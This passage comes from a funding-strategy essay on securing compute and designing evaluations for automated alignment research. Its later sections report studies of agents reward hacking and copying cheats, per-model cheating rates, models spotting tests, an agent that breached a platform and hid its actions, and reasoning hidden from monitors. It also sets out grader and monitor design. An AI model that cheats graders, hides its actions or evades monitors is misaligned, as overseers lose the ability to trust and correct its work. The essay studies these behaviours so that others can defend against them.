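| Hardware for open-weight models | About $48,000 a year for two rented H100s | Short if rented | Open models fall further behind closed ones | The user must contain its own agents | Low, since nobody can recall the weights |

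Buying chips outright protects a funder best against a provider's failure, but it requires the most work because the funder also needs power, cooling, network equipment and engineers. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) lists high-end machines in China at 14.1 million yuan for later delivery and up to 18 million yuan in stock. The configurations differ and no sales confirm these prices, but a buyer who needs machines immediately may be paying over a quarter more.

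Accountants usually write chips off evenly over six years, about 17% of the purchase price each year. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents in 2026 were 9% to 143% higher than this schedule implies, depending on the chip. Owners have therefore done well so far, but they would do much worse if a glut coincided with a new generation of chips.

Reserving cloud capacity means renting chips for a fixed period from a company that houses and maintains them. Quoted prices vary by source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53, 29% higher than an index of actual H100 deals. At $9.52 an hour, renting one B200 costs about $83,000 a year, and renting 1,000 would use most of the foundation's annual giving.

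In the Chinese listings, a funder gets a lower rent by committing to a longer lease. An eight-chip H100 machine costs 87,000 yuan a month on a one-year lease, about 15% more than on leases of four to five years in the same region. Another landlord offers 64 H200 machines for five years at 132,000 yuan each per month, with two months' deposit and two months' rent up front. The tenant would pay about $5 million at the start and commit to about $72 million in rent. A US foundation would have good reasons not to rent in China, but it should expect similar trade-offs elsewhere. If agents became good enough only halfway through such a lease, the funder would already have spent about $36 million on rent.

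Many companies that rent out chips are heavily in debt. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yield about 18%, according to Waters, and the debt of Nscale, a rival, rose from $137 million to $5.5 billion in three months. An 18% yield is about 13 points above what the US government pays. If bondholders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that gap implies a default risk of roughly 22% a year. This figure overstates the risk to customers, because lenders also want compensation for uncertainty and a bankrupt data center may keep running. But a customer who has paid two years ahead could still have to claim the money back alongside other creditors.

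Prepaid tokens are the simplest to buy, but their terms matter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative* reports that in December, OpenAI and Amazon announced credits of $50,000 per eligible customer for certain cybersecurity models, valid until March 31, 2027. These credits are free and useful for four months of work, but nobody could use credits with such terms to save AI labor for 2028. Credits counted in tokens of a named model protect against a price rise, unlike credits counted in dollars, but only until a better model makes the named one obsolete. A funder should ask for a fixed amount of work from the developer's best available model, and for a refund if the developer withdraws access.

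An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy at an agreed price. A priority right guarantees access ahead of most other buyers but usually doesn't fix the price. Both suit a funder that doesn't know when agents will be good enough to do alignment research. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* suggests using the foundation's capital to create a futures market for compute. A futures contract that settles in cash would pay out when prices rose, but the holder would still have to find chips.

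The last option is hardware that can run open-weight models. The 72-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's second experiment takes up about 144 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. It barely fits on two H100s, and training it takes many more. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would fill most of the memory of an eight-chip H200 machine. Researchers can retrain open-weight models, study their internals and remove their refusals, and no developer can withdraw them. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and a lag of that size could become a serious disadvantage.

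A foundation with no technical staff should leave hosting agents to others, because the host also has to keep them contained. OpenAI has far more engineers than any foundation, yet in July it failed to contain an agent, which breached the systems of the software platform Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide its actions (*OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, The Straits Times).

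### When prepaying wins

A simple test compares paying now with investing the money and buying later. Let *P*₀ be today's prepaid price for a unit of compute and *P*₁ the market price in *T* years. A dollar spent now buys 1/*P*₀ units, but with probability *d* the supplier never delivers, so it yields (1 − *d*)/*P*₀ on average. A dollar invested at a yearly return *r* grows to (1 + *r*)^*T*, which buys (1 + *r*)^*T*/*P*₁ units if there is anything to buy. If the chance of that is *a*, prepaying wins when

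*P*₁/*P*₀ > *a*(1 + *r*)^*T* ÷ (1 − *d*)

With a return of 30%, a two-year wait and a 10% risk of non-delivery, the right-hand side is 1.88 if supply is certain, so prepaying is worthwhile only if the price rises by more than 88%. If the funder has only a 50% chance of being able to buy later, the right-hand side drops to 0.94, and prepaying is better even if the price falls by almost 6%.

| Assumption changed | Later price as a multiple of the prepaid price, above which prepaying wins |
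|---|---|
| None (*a* = 1, *r* = 30%, *T* = 2, *d* = 10%) | 1.88 |
| Savings earn 4% a year | 1.20 |
| Savings grow tenfold in three years | 5.2 |
| Default risk as implied by CoreWeave's bonds (*d* = 39%) | 2.8 |
| Even chance of being able to buy later | 0.94 |
| The same, but unspent money is half as useful elsewhere | 1.41 |
| The funder uses only 60% of what it prepaid for | 3.1 |

The tenfold growth is the low end of what MacAskill and Davidson expect in Forethought's podcast episode. A funder who expects such returns should rarely prepay unless they also expect severe rationing. Their savings would grow 4.6-fold over two years, so at an unchanged price, prepaying would be better only if the chance of being able to buy compute or model access later were below about 20%.

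The test is too favorable to prepaying when *a* is low, because it gives no value to money that can't buy compute. The foundation could still use that money to pay researchers, or wait another year. If the money does a fraction *f* as much good as it would have done buying compute, *a* becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*f*. When *f* is one half, an even chance that compute will be available no longer justifies prepaying at an unchanged price.

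Prices from 2026 allow a rough check. Suppose a funder had prepaid in January, at that month's rents, for chips to use about a year later. With the same return and the same risk of non-delivery, rents had to rise by 44% over a year for this to pay off. They rose by more than that for the H200, the B200 and one workstation chip (up about 65%), but by only 35% for the H100. Prepaying would have paid off for three of the four, although chip owners who expected the shortage would have charged more than January's market rent.

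Non-delivery also does more harm in a shortage than in a glut, when the funder can replace the lost compute cheaply. Companies that rent out chips are most likely to go bankrupt in a glut, but in a shortage they have a strong reason to find a way out of an old contract and sell to someone who pays triple. A contract for use in a shortage therefore needs penalties that rise with the market price.

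The funder doesn't always have to pay in advance to fix a price. In the five-year H200 lease, the tenant pays about 7% of the total at the start and can keep the rest invested until each month's rent is due. If the landlord went bankrupt, the tenant would lose a few months' rent at most. So a reservation with monthly payments is usually much better than prepayment, provided the funder can use what it reserves.

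### Obsolete chips, idle hours and money for AI developers

The formula assumes that a unit of compute does as much research now as it will later. An hour on a 2026 chip will do less research than an hour on a 2028 chip, so comparing chip-hour prices exaggerates the savings from prepaying. A million tokens from a better model may also accomplish far more than a million from an old one, and a funder who prepaid for the old model gets none of that improvement. The ideal contract would promise a quantity of accepted results, but I doubt that suppliers would agree to it, and those that did would have good reason to game the definition of an accepted result.

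Idle capacity is the more immediate danger for the foundation, because it has few people to check results. At the costs in the earlier example, six full-time reviewers can check about 6,000 runs a year, which use $3 million of AI labor. If the foundation reserved $30 million worth, 90% would sit unused unless it could sublet the chips or find many more reviewers.

Prepaying also sends money to companies whose race the funder may want to slow. The foundation's share would be small. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), so a $50 million prepayment would cover about ten hours of it. But if all AI safety donors together bought $10 billion of tokens a year from OpenAI, that would be almost a tenth of the revenue it expects in 2027. The cash burn also matters for *d*, since a company that depends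 on investors to pay its bills could fail while it still owes its customers tokens.

*Just Compute* proposes a charity that would buy chips and share them among academics and nonprofits. One hoped-for effect was to slow the leading developers by using up chips they would otherwise get. This might work a little while power and memory are scarce, but extra demand also encourages manufacturers to build more chips. Slowing the leading developers is therefore a weak reason to buy chips, even during a shortage.

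### The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resources program

The OpenAI Foundation has made the most ambitious attempt to plan such purchases. Its AI Resources team, part of the AI Resilience program, is led by Lennart Heim, a researcher known for his work on compute policy. The foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Resources* uses "AI resources" to mean the work AI systems can perform, which is close to what AI labor means here. The team intends to secure this work, distribute it to grantees, and use some within the foundation.

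The team wants a portfolio of access arrangements that stays reliable whether demand, prices and AI capabilities rise quickly or slowly. It is recruiting at least two program officers, including one who would specialize in partnerships. That officer would explore buying and renting compute, compare offers on cost, security, delivery time, scale and counterparty risk, and work out with the finance, legal and tax staff how to pay. They would also manage the relationship with OpenAI PBC, the for-profit company, and obtain tokens and model access from it.

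The advertisement leaves open whether giving AI resources directly creates more value than giving cash. A reader of *Just Compute* made a good case for cash, which a grantee can spend with any cloud provider or on something else it needs more. Another reader replied that chip-hours may be underpriced today, in which case a charity that bought them early would own something that gained value, unlike ordinary credits. The proposal's author conceded that running a data center was probably too much overhead.

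Cash seems a better default than compute or model access. Providing these directly makes sense when the funder can get something its grantees can't, such as an unreleased model, guaranteed capacity in a shortage or a large discount. A funder can test this by offering grantees a choice between the resources and the same value in cash, priced at what the funder would pay. If most take the cash, they don't need the funder to secure the resources for them.

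Current grants suggest that many organizations still need money for other things far more than for compute or model access. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for its compute budget, and $22.7 million for general support in October. The OpenAI Foundation itself gave $50 million in unrestricted cash to 163 community nonprofits this year, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) stresses that they are free to choose any AI product or none. A program that hands out OpenAI tokens would give grantees much less freedom.

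The AI Resources team has not announced any purchase or grant, though it may have signed contracts it hasn't disclosed, since suppliers often prefer confidentiality. On November 23, the headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page included the appointment of alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board, but nothing about compute. On the foundation's other spending, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that it approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and has already paid out several hundred million.

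The OpenAI Foundation is better placed than any other funder to ask for early access to OpenAI's models. But nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI equity, so if the company failed, the foundation could lose its money and its main supplier at the same time. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that a coalition of critics wants the foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. Buying compute from OpenAI's competitors would reduce the supply risk, and the advertisement mentions dealing with suppliers across the market.

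The foundation also has a conflict of interest. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, so about a quarter of any profit the company makes on tokens it sells to the foundation accrues to the foundation's stake. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy. In a shortage, those directors might have to decide whether chips go to paying customers or to safety researchers. The foundation could show that it buys on merit by publishing the prices it pays and comparing them with rival offers.

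### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to the team's problem over the next four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

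Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team would have received a smaller share of the company's compute than the headline figure suggests. The promise covered only compute secured by mid-2023, and OpenAI's capacity has grown since, more than tripling in 2025 alone. A fifth of what the company had at the start of that year was less than 7% of what it had at the end. OpenAI could also have delivered most of the compute late in the four-year period. The team had no contract it could enforce and no outside party to complain on its behalf.

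A funder who negotiates for compute should insist on a set number of chip-hours per month, or an allotment that grows with the supplier's total capacity. The contract should name the people who can use the compute, require regular reports of what they received, and specify what the supplier must pay for any shortfall. These terms matter most in a shortage, when the supplier could use the same chips to train its next model or sell them at a high price.

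### What the foundation could sign now

The foundation could reserve a few million dollars of compute for pilots over the next year, pay for it monthly, and let grantees buy tokens at public prices. It could also open accounts with at least two model developers and two cloud providers, and pay a technical grantee to show that its agents also work on an open-weight model. Both steps cost little and would save weeks in an emergency.

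For later years, an option to buy compute is worth more to the foundation than a stock of chips. Suppose it could buy the right to purchase $100 million of compute in two years at today's price, and there is a one-in-four chance that the price will double by then and a three-in-four chance that it won't rise. The right saves $100 million if the price doubles and nothing if it doesn't. After allowing for a 10% risk of non-delivery and the 30% a year its money could earn elsewhere, the foundation should pay at most about $13 million for the option. If it also expects rationing, it could pay more for guaranteed delivery.

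The foundation should put more effort into model access than into chips. It and other funders could ask developers to give a short list of alignment groups monitored access to their best internal models at the ordinary price. *Model access for third-parties* argues that precedents set now may last, and that even three to five groups with full access could capture most of the benefit. One reader adds that companies will need secure interfaces anyway, because they will not want to trust all their employees, and that these interfaces would also make outside access safer and cheaper to provide.

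## Preparing evaluations and projects that AI agents can run

The foundation could sign a compute contract this month and still have almost nothing to run. Agents do well on problems that have already been turned into scored tasks, and alignment researchers have prepared few of those. Preparing a task costs little compared with the compute to run it, but it takes months, and the people who do it well are senior researchers in high demand. If a funder starts preparing tasks only once agents are good enough, it will be months before the agents can work on them.

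### What has to exist before the agents start

Chen and colleagues had six things in place before their agents began work on the ten alignment failures. The table compares these with what a different project would need. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Hobbhahn proposes building a large library of realistic situations and a list of worrying failures. Agents would then turn each combination of situation and failure into a test of how models behave.

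| What the project needs | Anthropic's experiment on ten failures | A grid of situations and failures (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| A written question | Which training method most reduces this failure without making the model worse at other things? | In which kinds of work does a given model misbehave, and how often? |
| Data and test models | Three to five benchmarks per failure, and small models that show it | 200 work situations, 10 failures, and models with known flaws |
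| A computing environment | One chip and about 30 minutes of training per method | Sealed copies of email, accounting and coding tools |
| A grader (whatever decides if the work is correct) | A separate program, with one benchmark hidden from the agents | An AI judge, checked against people's judgments |
| A budget and stopping rule | 48 hours, or until scores level off | A fixed sum, or until new tests stop revealing new problems |
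| Someone who can judge the result | Researchers who study the leading methods | An evaluation researcher who can reject whole batches |

The question "Is this model honest?" is too vague for an agent to work on. Anthropic's agents received a briefing that defined each failure as a specific behavior, gave the model's current score and listed the rules. One cell of the grid might cover a model that is closing a company's monthly accounts, finds a mistake it made last week, and can either report it or quietly fix it.

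With 200 situations and 10 failures, the grid has 2,000 cells, some of which will make no sense. The rest have to look real, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does in real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied this in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behavior in another. Their realism win rate is higher when audits are harder to tell from real use. In audits for cheating, it averaged 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when they gave the auditing model real codebases, tool definitions and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

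The models cheated about equally often in both versions, so the less realistic audits may have been accurate enough. That might not hold for models that are better at spotting tests. Deals for real material of this kind take time to negotiate, so the foundation could pay companies for it now, with customers' data removed.

The team also needs models with known flaws, because a test that every model passes may be a bad test. A good test flags the flawed model and passes the same model without the flaw. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that researchers call models they have deliberately made to misbehave "model organisms", after the fruit flies used in biology labs.

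When choosing benchmarks, Yueh-Han and colleagues also required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9, since a score near zero may mean that the model lacks the ability and a score near 1 leaves little to improve. They read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark. Doing the same for each of the ten failures in the grid would take about 83 hours at ten minutes per question or answer.

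The agents that build the tests need a sealed environment too. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to search actively for cheating. One form it found is solution contamination, in which an agent gets information that the evaluators did not mean it to have. Cutting off the internet prevents much of this and may do little harm to the agents' performance. Yueh-Han and colleagues detected no loss when they did so for agents working on sycophancy. Taking away the shared literature survey reduced the share of the gap the agents closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. These were single trials, but they suggest that a funder should pay for the survey and leave the internet off.

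A stopping rule matters because a full grid is expensive to run. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, the team needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. Doing that in 2,000 cells takes 300,000 runs, or $300,000 at an assumed $1 each. The team could instead start with ten runs per cell, for $20,000, and spend the rest of the budget on the cells where something went wrong.

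Having three people spend six months preparing the grid at $150 an hour would cost about $450,000. Ten such projects would cost about $4.5 million, less than a tenth of the $50 million a year that the foundation might add to its giving. The foundation would probably find it harder to recruit the thirty people than to pay them.

### Ranking the project areas by how well people can check the results

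Hobbhahn's areas differ most in how a person would confirm that an agent's result is correct. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest to check.

| Area | What agents produce | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Monitors that catch sabotage by other agents | Plant known sabotage and count how much the monitor catches |
| Auditing a model's behavior | Situations in which a model behaves badly | Run the situation again and read what the model does |
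| Auditing a model's internals | Concepts inside the model that suggest bad aims | See whether the method finds a flaw planted in a test model |
| Behavioral evaluations | Estimates of how often a model misbehaves | Judge whether the tests are realistic and representative |
| Conceptual research | Definitions, arguments and research plans | Ask experts, who may disagree or share the same mistake |

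Monitoring comes first because researchers can create test cases with known answers themselves. Hobbhahn reports good early results at Apollo from inserting artificial failures into records of real agent work, and he thinks this could produce millions of examples. However, planted sabotage may be easier to spot than real sabotage.

Audits of behavior are easier to check than evaluations because an audit only has to find a failure, which anyone can then confirm by rerunning the situation. An evaluation has to estimate how common the failure is, so the wrong mix of situations gives the wrong answer even if every test is sound. The team building the grid could therefore use it for audits at first, and estimate failure rates only for types of work where the team has records of real use for comparison.

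Audits of a model's internals are harder to check than audits of its behavior because it is unclear what would count as a finding. Hobbhahn suggests counting "egregiously misaligned" features, meaning patterns inside a model that correspond to dangerous ideas. One reader pointed out that a well-behaved model also needs such features to recognize bad behavior.

David Demitri Africa (2026) gives a similar ranking in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, from easiest to hardest: clearly specified technical work, open-ended technical work, formalization (turning a vague worry into a precise question), and strategic judgment. In March he expected AI to do nearly all of the specified work within 6 to 12 months. He expected formalization to roughly double in speed, with no step change for at least 18 months. He advised grantmakers to stop paying for implementation and to fund open-ended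 technical work and formalization.

Part of this forecast already looks too cautious. Africa thought well-defined mathematics might lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental machine learning, yet OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts less than seven months after he made the forecast. His forecast for formalization could still be right, because formalization has no equivalent of a proof checker.

### Why conceptual research is hardest to prepare

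Suppose an agent writes ten definitions of deception by an AI system. A definition can be precise and easy to measure but still miss what makes deception dangerous, and a reviewer has to catch that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls tasks like this "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". They have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help much if they share the flaw. Training agents to win reviewers' approval can make the problem worse, because the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers miss.

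Judging what many results show together is another such task. Suppose the odds that a model is scheming start out even, and ten papers each halve them. If the papers are independent, the probability drops to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and are worthless if it is, the probability is still about 10%. A thousand more papers that depend on the same assumption would still leave it at about 10%.

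Researchers can prepare practice material for which they know the right answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using questions whose answers are easy for experts to check but not for other people. Non-experts would try to judge the answers with help from AI, and researchers would compare their judgments with the experts' to see whether the help worked. The paper also suggests using finished research projects too recent to be in a model's training data. An agent would get the early notes, meeting records and code, and researchers would compare what it does next with what the people on the project did.

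The foundation could pay research groups to keep such records and share them with evaluators before publishing, because a project stops being a good test once models have trained on its results. Groups would have to start now, since nobody can reconstruct a year of abandoned ideas afterwards.

Expert grades are a simpler kind of data. If three senior researchers spend an hour apiece on each of 200 short research proposals, the grading takes 600 hours and costs $90,000. Their disagreements would also provide a baseline for judging AI graders. If two experts agree on which of two proposals is better only 70% of the time, an AI grader that agrees with an expert 70% of the time is about as good as another expert. Agents trained heavily against that grader might still mostly learn its quirks.

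Hobbhahn considers automated conceptual research the most valuable area on his list but expects many grants for it to fail early. Several small grants for data and expert grades seem a better start than one large grant for agents.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents try whatever raises their score, so the grader is the part of a project most likely to ruin it. Agents can also learn cheats from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

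Each agent received a programming problem whose test had one wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed. Under the instructions, agents could not write code to fit the test and had to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 4% of agents cheated when their team's record held only honest work, compared with 94% when it showed that a teammate had cheated and got away with it.

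Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

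The habit of cheating seems to last only as long as the agent's session. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Grantees should therefore start each task in a new session, as Yueh-Han and colleagues did.

These results may not apply to every model or project. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another team that found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a funder can't judge a model by its developer. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

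The shared record closely resembles the forum where Yueh-Han's agents posted their results and code. In a single trial without the forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap, down from 23.3%, so sharing is probably worth keeping. The agents seldom cheated, perhaps because an AI monitor had to approve each method's code before it ran. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Projects should probably also keep rejected code out of the shared record, though Vaid has not tested whether this helps.

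### What cheating rates mean for hidden checks and audits

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published the rates at which different models cheated across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and lists 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

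A funder can work out from these rates how good its hidden checks must be. Let *c* be the share of runs in which the agent cheats, *p* the share of honest runs that succeed, and *m* the share of cheats that the hidden check misses. If every cheat fools the visible grader, then

share of accepted results that are fake = *mc* ÷ (*mc* + *p*(1 − *c*))

The table uses the 10% success rate from the earlier calculation of cost per accepted result.

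| Model | Cheats in 1,000 runs | Fakes among accepted results, with no hidden check | Cheats a hidden check must catch to keep fakes below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 7% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41 | 30% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 509 | 91% | 99.90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 628 | 94% | 99.94% |

Even if a model cheats in only 4.1% of runs, nearly a third of the accepted results would be worthless, because honest successes are rare too. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment missed 0.6% of cheats, which is low enough for the first two models but not for the others. A sample of 172 is also too small to rule out a true miss rate of 3%, which would be slightly too high for Claude Fable 5.2.

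The cheapest models to run may therefore cost more than they save, and so may the open-weight models that the foundation might keep as a backup. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Long tasks give agents more chances to cheat. With 20 chances in a run, a model that takes 4.1% of them has a 57% chance of cheating at least once, and a model that takes 0.8% has a 15% chance. Large teams also raise the risk. If 140 agents share a record, about as many as $150,000 buys for a weekend, and each has a 0.8% chance of cheating on a given task, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one does. With a hidden check that catches 90% of cheats before the other agents see them, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 11%.

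People only need to audit a random sample of the results that the automatic checks accept. If they examine 300 and find no fakes, the funder can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the accepted results are fake. If each result takes two hours to examine, the audit costs $90,000, whether the project has produced 3,000 results or 300,000. This confidence depends on the auditors recognizing fakes, which is much harder in conceptual research than in programming.

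### Designing the grader

Researchers disagree somewhat about which hidden checks work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating in code, and that hidden tests added little. Hidden tests are still worth having for unclear cases, because a judge that runs on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots, while a hidden test doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code.

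Neither method would have stopped the most common cheat by Yueh-Han's agents, because nothing was wrong with the code or the model. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Projects should counter this by rescoring their leading results on new questions.

The monitor in that experiment read the agents' written reasoning, where one agent had described the scoring as "just a lottery". Funders shouldn't count on agents continuing to write such things down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

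Agents should not be able to see the grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks it could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would help with such a plot only when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible.

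A project can also measure how often its agents cheat by mixing impossible tasks like Vaid's in with the real ones. Any agent that appears to solve one has cheated. With 200 such tasks, the team could usually tell a model that cheats 1% of the time from one that cheats 5%. The grader should also count a correct report of a broken task as a success, so that agents have an honest alternative to cheating.

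Hobbhahn accepts that agents may end up gaming every measure of safety. He says this would be useful negative evidence, and that the funder should then probably stop the program. A funder that pays in stages can stop the program, but only if its hidden checks are good enough to detect the gaming.

### When better models or new research fashions overtake the work

Evaluation tools become outdated quickly. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, and by January it had added 70 scenarios and new measures to stop models from recognizing tests (Anthropic, *Petri 2.0*, 2026). A third version with a changed architecture came out in May, and Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). An add-on called Dish now runs tests with a model's real system prompt, which Anthropic says makes them far more realistic. A funder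 who had paid for a rival tool in the fall of 2025 would probably have had to rebuild much of it by spring.

A grant for an evaluation should therefore include money for upkeep. If a third of the tests in the $450,000 grid become useless every six months, replacing them at the original price costs $300,000 a year. Agents could do more of that work over time, and the software around a model is the easiest part for them to rewrite. Records of real work and experts' grades should remain useful for longer, so it makes sense to spend more on them.

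If the foundation waited until agents could write the whole evaluation, people would still have to judge whether the agents' tests were any good, and they would need a set of trusted tests for comparison.

Research agendas can lose favor even faster than tools become outdated. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks, toward work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Tens of millions of dollars had gone into the field by then, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

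The older goal may still be viable, however. In October the company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neuron signals it examined in one large model have a single main function, which would make such models much easier to understand. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this work important but thinks some of the excitement was excessive.

The foundation can't predict which methods will be popular in 2028, so it should prefer tests that suit any method. One such test is to find a secret aim planted in a model. Interpretability researchers can look for the aim inside the model, auditors can look for it in conversation, and both can still use the model if their methods change.

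### Leaks into training data, and help for capabilities research

A test loses much of its value if developers train on it, because a model can then pass without having become safer. Hobbhahn warns that building realistic audit scenarios is very similar to building the environments companies use to train their models. A developer could easily use the foundation's tests for training, by accident or on purpose.

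Keeping half of the questions private protects that half and also reveals leaks. Suppose a model scores 90% on 200 public questions and 80% on 200 private ones of the same difficulty. The gap is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. A gap of five points could easily be chance. The private questions can leak too, because a developer may see every question that researchers send to its model. The team therefore has to replace some of them after each use.

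The other worry is that tools for alignment research may also speed up work on making AI more capable. Hobbhahn expects this to be most serious for conceptual research, because an agent that learned to think well about vague alignment questions might also think well about capabilities. He argues that someone will build such agents anyway, since most AI companies plan to automate alignment research, and that some of the gains should be specific to safety. He also wants grantees to be careful about what they publish and to shut a project down if it helps capabilities more than safety.

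The first reply is weak, because people could use it to excuse almost any project, and building something a year earlier can matter a great deal. The point about specific gains is stronger for some projects than for others. A library of situations in which models hide their mistakes does little to help someone make a model more capable, while a general system for running research agents is useful to everyone, although the leading companies probably have better ones already.

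Before making a grant, the foundation could ask whether an AI company's capabilities team would pay for the same thing. If so, the foundation should usually let the company buy it, and instead fund the tests, expert grades and flawed models that companies have no commercial reason to produce.

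## Funding organizations that can absorb large compute grants

The foundation has no researchers, so it needs grantees to run the agents and judge what they produce. Until now, the amount of money an organization could use well has depended mostly on how fast it could hire. With AI labor, a group of 20 people could raise its token bill from $1 million to $100 million within weeks without hiring anyone, but it might learn hardly anything more.

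### What it takes to spend $100 million well

At $22 an hour, $100 million pays for about 4.5 million agent-hours, or 520 agents running continuously for a year. The inference for all ten alignment failures in Anthropic's second experiment cost about $9,600, roughly a ten-thousandth of $100 million. Nobody has shown that an alignment project can keep producing useful results across that range of spending.

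An organization therefore needs a pipeline, meaning a repeatable procedure that turns compute into checked results, and some evidence that the results improve with spending. Yueh-Han and colleagues have a small pipeline, which reached its limit at very different points for different failures. For reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its goal is measured, agents proposed only 44 methods and the best closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score. More compute would be almost useless there until someone writes a harder test. For sycophancy, the best of 221 methods closed 26% of the gap, and it isn't clear that ten times as many methods would close the rest.

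The organization also needs people to check the work. At the earlier illustrative costs of $500 in compute and two hours of review per run, $100 million of compute pays for 200,000 runs. Reviewing them would take 200 people a year and cost another $60 million. Automatic checks therefore have to reject most runs before a person sees them, and engineers have to build those checks. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 to combine alignment theory with experiments and automation, expects much of this engineering to be mundane, such as better prompts, ordinary software tests, and tools that let a model check its work against a model from another family.

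Resolution also argues that good security may become a condition for using the best models, because developers may refuse to share them with groups that could leak them. Security is much cheaper per person in a large organization. If it cost $3 million a year regardless of the organization's size, ten groups of eight people would pay $30 million in total, while one group of 80 would pay $3 million.

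Finally, an organization needs a way to get its results into the models that companies build. One of the best methods from Anthropic's first experiment gained only half a point on a production model, even though an Anthropic team had found it. An outside group should know which developer will test its method before spending $100 million to refine it.

Better models may not make up for missing reviewers or partners. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* is a position paper that disputes the assumption that alignment research is limited mainly by the capability of AI models, pointing to structural barriers that more capable models would not remove. Some forecasters use that assumption to argue that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

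### Hobbhahn's staged grant

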